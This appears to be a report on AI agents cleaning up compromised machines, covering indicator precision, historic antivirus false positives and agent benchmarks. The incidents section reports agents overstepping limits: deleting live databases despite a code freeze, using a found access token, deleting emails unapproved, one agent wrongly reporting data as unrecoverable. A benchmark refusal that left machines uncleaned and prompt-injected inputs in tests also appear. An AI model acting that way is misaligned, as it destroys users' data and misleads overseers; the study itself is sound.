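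A warning is usually better than a filter for addresses at hosting providers such as Amazon, because attackers rent servers there too. A filter would discard the attacker's address along with the harmless ones. A warning can stop the agent from blocking an address but still let it search the logs for that address.

The company can build its own list of known-good files by hashing everything on a freshly installed machine and in every program it has approved. It should list hashes rather than names or folders, because an attacker can give a malicious file any name. A public list can't fully replace the company's own because, as MISP's handbook notes, a false positive in one organisation may not be one in another. For example, some IT departments use remote-administration products that others don't.

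Known-good lists can leave out legitimate systems. In Yang and colleagues' data, the most persistent "attacker", active for 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. Entries that should be removed may also stay for years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes how exceptions that suppress false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Each exception can let an attacker go undetected, so it should have an owner, a reason and a review date.

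### Counting matches in past data

Before the agent acts on an indicator, it should search the records that the company already holds and count the matches. A search changes nothing on any machine. Suppose the four indicators in the example give these counts:

- The malicious file's hash matches 15 machines.
- The library's hash matches 40,000.
- The shared web host's address matches 900, all of which connected to it in the past month.
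- The wildcard path matches 12,000.

If an indicator matches 40,000 machines, either the attacker has reached most of the company or the indicator is wrong. Installation dates help to decide which. If the indicator is a library that most of these machines had a year before the malicious package existed, the attacker didn't put it there. But the agent shouldn't discard an indicator just because it matches many machines, since an attacker who tampers with a popular program's update can reach every machine that installs it.

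A search that finds no matches is also easy to misread. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, one design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result could mean that the machine is clean, that the agent searched the wrong dates, or that the records no longer exist. The supercomputing centre kept its connection logs for only two years, and Paine and colleagues point out that an attacker may have altered the records. So the agent should report the number of matches along with how many machines and which dates the search covered.

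### Corroboration from different evidence

Suppose all 20 compromised machines match both the shared host's address and the wildcard path. Precision is then about 2% for the address alone and 0.2% for the path alone. If the two matches are independent among healthy machines, about 211 healthy machines will match both, so requiring both raises precision to about 9%.

That is enough to justify a closer look at 231 machines, but not to justify deleting anything. The agent could next check whether each `update.exe` has a valid signature from a software maker. If 2% of the copies on healthy machines and all of the attacker's copies lack one, the check leaves about four healthy machines and the 20 compromised ones. Precision is then about 83%. Corroboration can also make a clean-up more complete, because this search found the five recompiled copies that the malicious file's hash missed.

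This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose one of the harmless websites on the shared host belongs to a company that makes a popular desktop program. Every machine with that program has an updater at the suspicious path that contacts the suspicious address. The agent would find thousands of machines that match both indicators for the same harmless reason.

### Saying what each indicator may be used for

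After these checks, the company should label each indicator by whether a match may support watching, blocking or deletion. The company has to set the label itself, because the risk depends on what else its machines use. Deletion needs the strongest evidence and an indicator that identifies exactly what to delete. An address, for example, can justify blocking a connection but doesn't identify which file to remove.

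STIX distinguishes malware, which is written to do harm, from tools, which are legitimate software that an intruder used. Vasan and colleagues note that a recipient can block malware immediately, whereas a tool may be running legitimately in the recipient's own network. Each of the three models they tested classified 19 of 21 programs correctly.

However, the models were much worse at linking the programs to the right hashes and attack techniques. There were 38 correct links, but GPT-5.5 produced 67 and the open-weight model GLM 5.2 produced 73. Some of the wrong links joined one program's hash to another program. A similar error could link the library's hash to the malicious program, and an agent that trusted the link would treat the library as malware.

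For the four indicators in the example, the checks lead to these verdicts:

| Indicator | Matches | What the checks find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious file's hash | 15 | On no known-good list; absent before the attack | May support deleting that file |
| Library's hash | 40,000 | Signed by a known maker; common long before the attack | Reject |
| Shared web host's address | 900 | Belongs to a hosting company; serves many harmless sites | Watch |
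| Wildcard path | 12,000 | Mostly signed updaters | Watch; never delete by path alone |

If the responders know which domain name the attacker used on the shared host, the agent should search for that name instead of the host's address.

### How many security alerts are false

The false-positive rates in the calculations above are invented. Real figures for security alerts vary enormously, partly because people mean different things by "false".

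The best-known figure for false alarms among security alerts, 99%, is an estimate from one interviewee. It appears in the title of *99% False Positives*, for which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, one participant said that one in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The interviewees attributed most of the false alarms to "benign triggers", where a rule detects what it was written to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java that the company has decided to keep.

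Yang and colleagues studied 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. They found that at least 49% were benign triggers and 27% were failed attacks, and they couldn't explain another 24%. Only 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%, were linked to successful attacks, and all but 13 of those came from a single break-in through a database server. The network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks over the full four years of the study.

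An alert that correctly reports an attack can still lead to over-removal if the attack failed. In that case there is nothing on the machine to remove, so the alert counts as a false match for a clean-up agent.

*ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches a company's own AI agents for signs of attack or data leaks. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems, 17% to be correct but harmless, and 49% to be false. These figures aren't comparable with Yang and colleagues' much worse results for raw alerts, because two automated stages had already chosen which alerts to send to a person.

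Measured rates also depend on people's judgement. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 security staff real alarms from their own workplace. The staff were right in 83% of cases but could hardly ever give a correct reason. If a company estimates an indicator's precision from its analysts' past verdicts, the estimate will include some of their mistakes.

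### The cost of waiting

Checking takes time, and a new indicator may be useful for only a few days before the attacker changes the file or server. Paine and colleagues warn that a defender who doesn't block an indicator while the attacker is still using it has missed a chance to stop the attack. They also think checking by hand works only at small scale.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 break-in at the American retailer Target, where a newly installed security product detected the malware and could have deleted it automatically, but security staff had switched that function off. One team passed the alarm on to another, which ignored it, and the attackers stole customers' card details. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security teams avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because their tools raise so many false alarms. Poor precision can therefore also lead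 to incomplete removal, because people learn to ignore or disable tools that work.

Most of the checks are database queries that a program can run quickly, and the company doesn't have to finish them all before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time" policies because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring the signals makes detection useless. For a clean-up agent, weak evidence can justify closer monitoring immediately, and sometimes brief isolation while the agent checks further. The evidence needed for each step depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

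If the agent isolated all 69 flagged machines for an hour, it would immediately cut off 19 compromised machines and inconvenience the users of about 50 healthy ones. Many companies would accept that, provided none of the 50 was an essential server. Isolating every machine that has the library would stop most of the company from working for that hour. So even in an emergency, the agent should count how many machines match an indicator before it isolates any of them.

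## How removal goes too far

Counting matches protects the company against bad indicators, but an agent can remove too much even when every indicator is correct. It can delete more than the indicator points to, delete something that legitimate software relies on, or act on the wrong machine.

### Four kinds of over-removal

The library is harmless, but its hash leads to a false match. If the agent then deletes the library from all 40,000 machines, it has removed a legitimate file even though the deletion worked as planned.

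An agent can also start from a true match and remove too much. Suppose the malicious file on a compromised laptop is in a folder where the employee also keeps two years of contracts. If the agent deletes the whole folder instead of just the file, it deletes the contracts too. A defender who worries about incomplete removal will be tempted to delete the folder because the attacker may have left other files there. Similarly, wiping a whole server because of one malicious scheduled task is reasonable if the attacker had full control of the server, but probably excessive if the attacker only had an ordinary user's account there.

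An agent can delete the right thing and still break something else. The malicious package may do the useful job employees installed it for. If it converts documents, someone in finance may have written a script that uses it to produce the nightly invoices. The package has to be removed, but the invoices will stop. Or the attacker may have replaced one of the accounting program's files with a doctored copy that still does the original's job. If the agent deletes the copy without restoring the original, the program won't start.

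Security fixes seem to have caused the same problem at American banks and the National Security Agency in November 2026. AI models had been finding software flaws faster than IT staff could test the fixes. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed fixes to an outage of the agency's internal communications and to a series of banking outages. The founder of an AI company told Forlini that the AI may not know what else a fix will break, and that the person who approves it sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Another interviewee, from the National Cybersecurity Alliance, thought the disruption was worth it, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses.

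The agent can also act on the wrong machine or account. Suppose a log shows that the laptop at 10.20.4.17 contacted the attacker's server on Monday. Office networks often assign addresses temporarily, and by Wednesday this address belongs to a different laptop. If the agent isolates the laptop that has the address on Wednesday, it will cut off a healthy machine and leave the compromised one online. Similarly, it can confuse the accounts of two employees who are both called J. Smith.

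Checking the indicators prevents only the false match. In the other three cases the indicator is good, but the agent needs to know something about the company: what else is in the folder, what uses the file, or who had the address on Monday. All four mistakes can also destroy evidence that the responders need.

### Why scale changes the harm

A technician can often repair one of these mistakes on a single laptop within an hour or two. When an agent makes the same mistake on thousands of machines, the harm depends heavily on whether they all fail at once.

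Large companies set up most of their computers from one image, a master copy of the operating system, programs and settings. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of stopping a machine from starting, and the agent takes it on 1,000 machines. If the machines differ and their failures are unrelated, about ten will fail and the helpdesk can deal with them. If the machines are identical and the danger lies in something they share, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but losing all 1,000 machines at once can close an office. An advantage of identical machines is that a trial on a few shows what will happen to the rest, and staged rollout relies on this.

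Repair can also take far longer than the deletion did. An agent might delete the library from 40,000 machines in a few minutes. If a technician needs 15 minutes to repair each one by hand, the repairs take 10,000 hours, or 25 working days for a team of 50. A central tool could do it much faster, but only if the machines can still receive commands. If the deletion disables networking or the endpoint program itself, the agent can no longer reach the machines to reverse it. Deliberate isolation is easier to reverse, because endpoint programs usually keep their own connection open while they block everything else.

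The harm depends on what the isolated machines do as well as how many there are. If the agent isolates the only server that checks passwords, nobody in the company can log in, and the responders may be locked out too.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

Antivirus software caused this kind of failure long before anyone used language models for clean-up. Many large organisations ran McAfee's product, and the company sent out new virus descriptions daily in numbered files. It released file 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, according to a statement that Krebs on Security (2010) published the same day.

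The new file was meant to detect a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On machines with Windows XP Service Pack 3, it also matched `svchost.exe`, a genuine part of Windows that runs background services for many other programs. Malware often hides inside that process, so scanners have good reason to monitor it, but Windows can't work properly without it.

McAfee's software then quarantined the file, moving it to where Windows could no longer run it. Newton (2010), in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, passed on Microsoft's list of symptoms. Some machines shut down, some crashed to a blue screen, and others kept running without a network connection. Many restarted repeatedly.

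Companies managed McAfee's product from a central program called ePolicy Orchestrator. In *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, a bulletin for the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center, Bruneau (2010) wrote that this program appeared to have spread the faulty file faster, and that it couldn't undo the damage because the affected machines were offline. McAfee withdrew the file and issued a corrected one, but this only helped machines that could still download it.

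For the rest, somebody had to go to each computer, start it in Windows' "Safe Mode", copy in a small correction file, restore `svchost.exe` if it was missing, and restart. One administrator who replied to Bruneau expected to walk to 1,000 machines with a USB stick. Another could repair some machines remotely with a script that fetched the correction at each startup, but it worked only where `svchost.exe` was still in place. A third, who had a test group that received every update first, reported that none of the company's machines seemed to be affected.

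The faulty McAfee update hit police departments, hospitals and the chip maker Intel, according to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010). About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, according to a spokesperson cited in a news agency report in the Deccan Herald.

Nobody seems to know how many machines failed. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gave early estimates of 30,000 to 60,000. The Deccan Herald reported that McAfee couldn't give a figure, and estimated from online postings that at least several thousand computers were affected, perhaps even hundreds of thousands. eWeek's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* reported that, according to McAfee, the update affected 0.5% of its corporate customers.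 That percentage makes the failure sound smaller than it was, because it counts customers rather than computers, and Bruneau heard of single networks with thousands of machines down.

A clean-up agent could repeat almost every step of this. The library in the invented case is less essential than `svchost.exe`, but if the endpoint program loaded it, deleting it would cut the agent off from 40,000 machines. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger outage in July 2024, also on machines that shared the same software.

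### Two errors that left more machines working

McAfee had made a similar mistake four years earlier, in March 2006, when its update 4715 mistook many ordinary programs for a virus called W95/CTX. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* (2006) collected reports from administrators whose scanners had flagged Microsoft Excel, parts of Oracle's database software, and files with common names such as `setup.exe`. One administrator counted 3,700 quarantined files on just over 100 computers. The scanner could also remove programs from a shared file server through network drives.

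These were mostly applications and utilities, so many of the computers could still start and connect. How much customers lost depended largely on whether they had set the scanner to quarantine files or delete them. Customers could put quarantined files back, and McAfee released a tool to help, but they needed a backup or Windows' own restore function to recover deleted ones. One administrator mistook the alarms for a virus outbreak and ordered a scan of every machine on the network, which quarantined hundreds more files on each one.

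On 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender deleted harmless files by mistake. Most were shortcuts, the small files behind the icons in the Start menu and taskbar. Defender has a rule that stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that a series of faulty updates made this rule match the harmless files and delete them. Customers who hadn't switched the rule to blocking mode lost nothing.

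The faulty Defender update deleted shortcuts but left the programs in place. Neowin's *Microsoft says it can't restore Defender-deleted shortcuts on Windows 11 and 10* reported errors in some programs that depended on a shortcut file. Losing shortcuts doesn't take a machine off the network, so administrators could send out a repair script instead of visiting each desk. The corrected update stopped further deletions but didn't restore the missing shortcuts. Microsoft published scripts to recreate them, and some administrators wrote their own because they had trouble with Microsoft's, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*.

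To repair the damage from a bad indicator, the company needs not only to withdraw the indicator but also to have a copy of what the agent removed and a way to put it back on the machine.

### AI agents that have deleted live systems

AI agents have already destroyed databases and servers that people were using, mostly while writing software or running cloud systems.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. But the agent's development work used the same database as the live site, and the agent had enough access to delete it. The agent deleted the database, erasing records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

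The agent then told Lemkin that the data was permanently lost. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback function. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

A case from February 2026 comes closest to a security clean-up, because the agent's job was to remove some things and leave the rest. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. Grigorev manages cloud servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. The file was still on an old computer, so Terraform on the new one had no record of what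 already existed and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent, Claude Code, to delete only the duplicates.

The agent first identified the duplicates and deleted them through Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets, and the agent replaced the current file with the old one. It then said that a single `terraform destroy` command would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent run it. But the old state file listed the live platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database after 24 hours.

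If the state file had listed only the duplicates, the command would have been fine. A person watching saw the agent name the command before running it but didn't know that the file had changed. The agent had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the two projects' infrastructure separate, but Grigorev overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month.

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. It found an access token on the user's computer that worked for PocketOS's entire account at Railway, a cloud provider, and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent sent its command directly to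 Railway's servers, where it took effect at once.

The backups seemed to be gone too, but Railway later recovered all the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the provider's own blog, Abdelwahab explains that direct commands now have the same 48-hour delay.

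Reports of other cases from 2026 give less detail. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July, and that backups restored only part of the data. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that miscalculated the path to the user's home directory in a deletion command and erased the whole directory. It also describes an assistant, OpenClaw, that deleted a user's emails without approval. The user believed that OpenClaw had lost the instruction to wait when it summarised its conversation history.

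Other agents have caused similar accidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports of incidents involving AI agents and found 72 in which an action the agent chose caused real harm. No attacker was involved in 62 of them. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases, and the most common cause was acting on a wrong target, in 23. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Neither collection can show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing goes wrong. News reports may also be unreliable. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

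As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent doing this kind of damage while cleaning up after an intrusion. That is only weak evidence that clean-up agents are safe, because few teams let them remediate without a person's approval, and a company that has just been breached has little reason to publicise a second failure.

### What an agent adds to the old risk

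McAfee's scanner treated every copy of `svchost.exe` the same way, so a trial on one machine with an affected version of Windows would have revealed the problem. An agent is harder to test because it writes its commands as it goes. In a trial, Grigorev's agent might have deleted duplicates one by one and never run `terraform destroy`.

Improvised commands can also go wrong in small technical ways. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 50, the agent understood the task but went too far. For example, one agent was asked to delete the files it had created and deleted all of the project's code. In 27, the agent used a tool incorrectly. One put quotation marks in the wrong places and wiped an entire drive. Another tried to delete a file named `~`, which the command shell reads as the user's home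 directory, and deleted that directory instead.

Attackers choose the names of their malicious files. An attacker who expects an agent to clean up could use a name like this so that a careless deletion command does more damage than the malware.

Zhong and colleagues found that the harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the report allows it to be judged. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

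Agents also misread their surroundings. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and paired nearly all of them with a matching version that lacked the hazard. In their version of the Replit case, the user reports a bug during a code freeze, and the project's documentation states that its tests use the live database. An agent that fixes the bug and runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 records without ever issuing a deletion command. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 where the tests used a temporary database.

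Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models tested caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. For two of the models, Wang and colleagues also examined what the agent had read before it acted. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had already read the evidence of the hazard but did not name the hazard before taking the harmful step.

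These rates come from situations in which an agent had already made a mistake, so they are a poor guide to everyday work. They are also improving. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilt incidents it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Wang and colleagues also ran two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on ten destructive incidents, and neither caused any harm in nine of them. In the Replit case, both asked for permission.

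Both products failed in the tenth incident every time. Some files on a Mac are only placeholders for contents stored in Apple's cloud. The agents copied the placeholders, the copies passed the user's check, and the agents then deleted the originals. A clean-up agent that copies a file to safety before deleting it could lose the contents in the same way. Sonnet 5.5 avoided this mistake.

### What an agent can check before it deletes

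An agent can also prevent some over-removal by investigating files before it removes them. Besides checking the signature on `svchost.exe` and counting the copies, it could list the services that run inside it. On the finance department's machine, it could search for scripts that use the malicious package and warn somebody about the invoices before removing the package. A fixed query can do part of this with less computation, but only for the dependencies its author thought of.

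The wording of the tool result seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues took the rebuilt incidents that each model had failed most often and added a note after every tool output. When the note contained no information about the hazard, the models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. When it gave the hazard as a bare fact, they caused harm in 58% to 82%. When it also gave the consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one of 40 sessions, and the other four models in at most 62%. Repeating the rule against making changes, this time in the user's message, helped much less, and the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions.

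This suggests that "40,000 machines have this file" is a weaker warning to a clean-up agent than "deleting this file will stop the accounting program on 40,000 machines". But some program or person has to work out the consequence first. A 62% failure rate is also far too high to rely on a warning alone.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds every change in a temporary layer, reports the effects of each command to the agent, and makes the changes permanent only when the user agrees. They gave an agent 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged other files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, so the agent left it, but the user could still reject it.

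This works well for files, but a clean-up also kills processes, disables accounts and cuts connections, and the effects may appear on another machine hours later. An agent could watch for those effects too, and it should halt if the first ten machines stop responding after a deletion. But an attacker can also disable machines, and an agent that blames the attacker may hurry to clean the remaining thousands, much like the administrator who responded to McAfee's false alarms in 2006 by scanning the whole network.

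## What tests show about agents that clean up compromised machines

Researchers gave language models copies of servers from real break-ins and had them write clean-up plans, but not carry them out. Unlike the coding agents that wiped databases, these models most often failed by removing too little. Their plans dealt with the obvious malware but left the attacker other ways back in. In a simulation where agents could isolate machines and reset accounts themselves, they often chose the wrong machines and accounts.

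### Ten attacked servers

For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up ten cloud servers and broke into each over a network, using publicly known weaknesses. The team, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, chose the attacks to resemble what it had seen on 372 real compromised servers. In eight of the ten, the attacker installed a miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency.

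The team then made a read-only copy of each server's disk. An agent received the copy, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to write reports on the break-in and the server's weaknesses, plus a remediation plan.

By design, only 30–40% of the attacker's actions raised alerts. In one case the attacker got in through an unprotected database, added their own log-in key to the administrator's account, installed a miner and set it to run again after a restart. The security product raised two alerts, both about the connection the attacker used to type commands. The agent had to find everything else by searching the disk.

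Security experts divided the cases into 280 checkpoints. Most checkpoints covered a single thing to find, fix or both. Detection was worth up to three points per checkpoint, one each for finding the problem, citing evidence and naming the right cause. Planning was worth up to two, one for a correct fix and one for a complete fix, which had to include checking the result and considering side effects.

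Three language models marked the reports, and the team averaged their scores. Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72–75% of checkpoints. All three were also among the 23 models tested, but the team found little sign that they favoured models from their own families. A human expert who marked a sample of 60 checkpoints agreed closely with the judges but was slightly more lenient.

These are the average scores of five of the models:

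| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine cases) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning, and none of them fully solved a single case.

Opus 4.7 led on both detection and planning, but its averages cover only nine cases because it refused every attempt at a tenth, which involved a worm (a program that spreads itself, here by infecting other software projects). It still leads when the other models' averages leave out that case. If the refusal counts as zero, its scores fall to 71.1% on detection, behind Opus 4.6, and 59.2% on planning, behind Sonnet 4.5. Zero seems fairer for a company in the middle of an incident, because a refusal leaves its machines uncleaned.

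The models averaged 75.4% at finding malicious files, processes and addresses, but 58.8% at finding persistence, which is whatever an attacker installs to survive a restart or a clean-up. An ordinary scanner that compared the same disks with known patterns scored 43.6% and 2.1% on the same two tasks. A company that rejects agents because they miss things may therefore end up relying on a scanner that misses far more.

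### What the plans left behind

In one of the simpler cases, the attacker guessed the administrator's password and set up three ways to restart the miner: a scheduled task, a background service and a line in `.bashrc`, a settings file that loads whenever the administrator opens a command shell. All 23 models found the task and the service, but 15 missed the `.bashrc` line. If a responder then logged in as the administrator to check the cleaned server, opening the shell would run the attacker's line again.

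The models sometimes found a back door but left it in place. On one Windows server, the attacker had planted a trigger that ran whenever somebody logged in to the database. Models noticed the trigger, but their planning scores for removing it were close to zero. On another Windows server, the attacker had guessed the helpdesk's weak password and then gained full control through a badly protected service. Most plans removed the attacker's programs but left both weaknesses in place. Only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing them.

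Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between detection and planning to incomplete fixes rather than wrong actions. The models usually began with a correct command, such as killing a process or deleting a file. But they left out the steps that should follow, such as replacing stolen passwords, blocking the miner's connection, or confirming that the company's own service still worked.

The finding that plans were incomplete is a useful correction to a discussion that concentrates on over-removal, but "incomplete" covers two problems. A plan loses the same mark whether it leaves a stolen password in use, which helps the attacker, or never checks that the company's service survived, in which case it may have removed too much. In one case, almost no plan checked that the company's application was still running after the clean-up. In another, the fix was to take administrator rights away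 from anonymous users, and the plans rarely included a warning that this could also cut off legitimate users who connected without logging in.

The instructions may also have reduced the number of wrong actions, so an agent with looser instructions might delete more. Every agent's instructions told it to recommend backup or quarantine over deletion. The instructions for the Windows servers also said that another agent would run each command on a live server without supervision, and that a person should handle any command that could lock the company out.

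Part of the incompleteness seems fairly easy to fix. Wang and colleagues gave several models a written version of a professional response team's general routine, without any answers to the ten cases. GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83% on the guessed-password case, and Opus 4.7's rose from 49% to 75% for persistence. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one case and 11 on another, probably because it stopped after working through the routine and didn't look for traces the routine didn't mention.

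### Why a partial clean-up can be worse than none

In the invented company, the malicious file's hash finds a match on only 15 of the 20 compromised machines. If the agent deletes the file from those 15, the attacker loses contact with them within minutes and knows that the company has noticed. The attacker can then use the other five to recompile the program, switch to a new server and erase logs, which makes the company's indicators useless.

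The company has a report that all 15 matches are clean. If it closes the case and ends the extra monitoring, the last five machines will be harder to find than they were before the clean-up began.

For this reason, responders often prefer to find all of an attacker's footholds first and then remove them together. An agent that deletes each item immediately takes that choice away from them. But waiting gives the attacker more time, so if the attacker is copying customer records, the company should probably cut the connection immediately, even though the attacker will notice.

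A more drastic option is to wipe a server and reinstall it from a trusted copy. This removes nearly everything the attacker left on its disk, including things no model found. But it doesn't cancel stolen passwords, and if the reinstalled server has the same weakness, the attacker can get back in the same way. In the helpdesk case, a server reinstalled with the old password and service settings would be just as easy to break into.

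### What a written plan can't show

SecRespond can't measure how much damage an agent would do, because the agents wrote plans but executed nothing. The judges gave a plan no marks on a checkpoint if it included, without a warning, a step that could lose data or interrupt a service. But a judge who only reads the plan may not know that, for example, an accounting program needs a file the plan deletes. The test also gave no agent the chance to mistake a healthy machine for a compromised one, because every server was compromised and the agents knew this from their instructions.

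Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the test, but there seem to be no published scores for them. They would probably do better, since Opus's planning score rose from 56.4% in version 4.5 to 58.0% in 4.6 and 65.7% in 4.7. But Kimi's planning score fell from 50.7% in K2.5 to 43.0% in K2.6, so a newer version won't necessarily do better.

A high score on an investigation test can also hide errors that would matter in a clean-up. The agent in *SIR-Bench* did worst on malicious-file alerts, where it dismissed only 47.8% of the false alarms. Its overall score was still 0.942 out of 1, because the formula gives catching attacks nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms. *SIR-Bench* justifies this weighting because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct security harm. That is reasonable when an analyst reads the verdict, but not when an agent acts on it, because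 a false alarm could then lead the agent to delete a harmless file.

### When agents act on the wrong target

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested agents in a simulator where they could contain an attack by isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. The agent reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain prompt injections, while a simulated attacker moves in stages from a phishing email towards stealing data. The agent has 15 steps, and its containment score depends on the actions it takes, not on what it writes in its report.

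Four models each handled 40 incidents. GPT-5.2 took a containment action in every incident, on average at about the fourth step, and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of incidents. Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and took a wrong action in 45% of incidents. When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they also acted against other targets. Depending on the model, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target. Barnes concludes that the models could detect the attack but lacked restraint.

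Sonnet 4.5's better result comes largely from acting less often. It contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents. It made at least one wrong move in 18 of the 25 incidents where it did act (72%), which is not far below GPT-5.2's rate.

The scoring also fails to penalize missed containments. A correct containment earns one point, and a wrong one loses half a point, up to a limit. GPT-5.2 therefore got a higher total than Sonnet 4.5, 3.07 against 2.37, despite its many wrong actions. Barnes warns that the total isn't enough to decide whether an agent is ready for use.

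These results are compatible with SecRespond's, because each test mainly counts a different error. The same agent can isolate a healthy machine and leave the attacker's key on a compromised one. Both tests used models that are now out of date, so the error rates matter less than the fact that the two errors can occur together.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports 18 trials in which agents could block traffic on a small test network during an attack. The agents contained the attack in 13. In four others, the software rejected the agent's report because it didn't fit the required format, and in the last, the agent chose to do nothing. The strict format keeps malformed commands off the network, but it also left those four attacks uncontained. All 18 trials included an attack, so they don't measure how often the agents would block traffic when nothing was wrong.

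### A recovery that can't go backwards

Speed is another common measure of success. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) report in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* that their agent recovers from incidents up to 23% faster than three much older general models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The agent uses a small language model that they trained on 50,000 examples. At each step it proposes three actions, simulates the outcome of each, and chooses the one with the shortest predicted recovery.

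The recovery is simulated too. It consists of six yes-or-no conditions:

- The attack is contained.
- The defenders know how far it spread.
- They have preserved the evidence.
- The attacker has lost access.
- The system is protected against a repeat.
- Services are running again.

A language model predicts which of six conditions each action will satisfy, and the recovery is complete when all six are met. Each action counts as one unit of time, or two if GPT-5.2 labels it unnecessary. A plan that never completes the recovery counts as 20 units.

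In the simulation, a condition such as "services are restored" can change from false to true but never back. Suppose services are running again and the agent then deletes a file that the mail server needs. In a real company the mail server would stop, but the simulated services stay restored, and the mistake adds at most two units to the count. Wiping a disk adds no more than blocking one address. The count also leaves out the agent's planning time, which averaged 20 minutes for a five-action plan.

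The 23% is therefore evidence that the agent needs fewer or better-chosen steps in the test, but not that a company would resume work sooner or that the agent would do less damage in the process. Gao and colleagues call for more realistic estimates of how long actions take and a fuller assessment of the actions.

### What a test of over-removal would have to measure

A test of over-removal needs something the agent can break. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) presents an agent that investigates intruders who touch fake cloud resources. The agent's findings could trigger automatic remediation, but the project didn't test this, partly because its environment had no production systems to remediate and partly because of safety questions.

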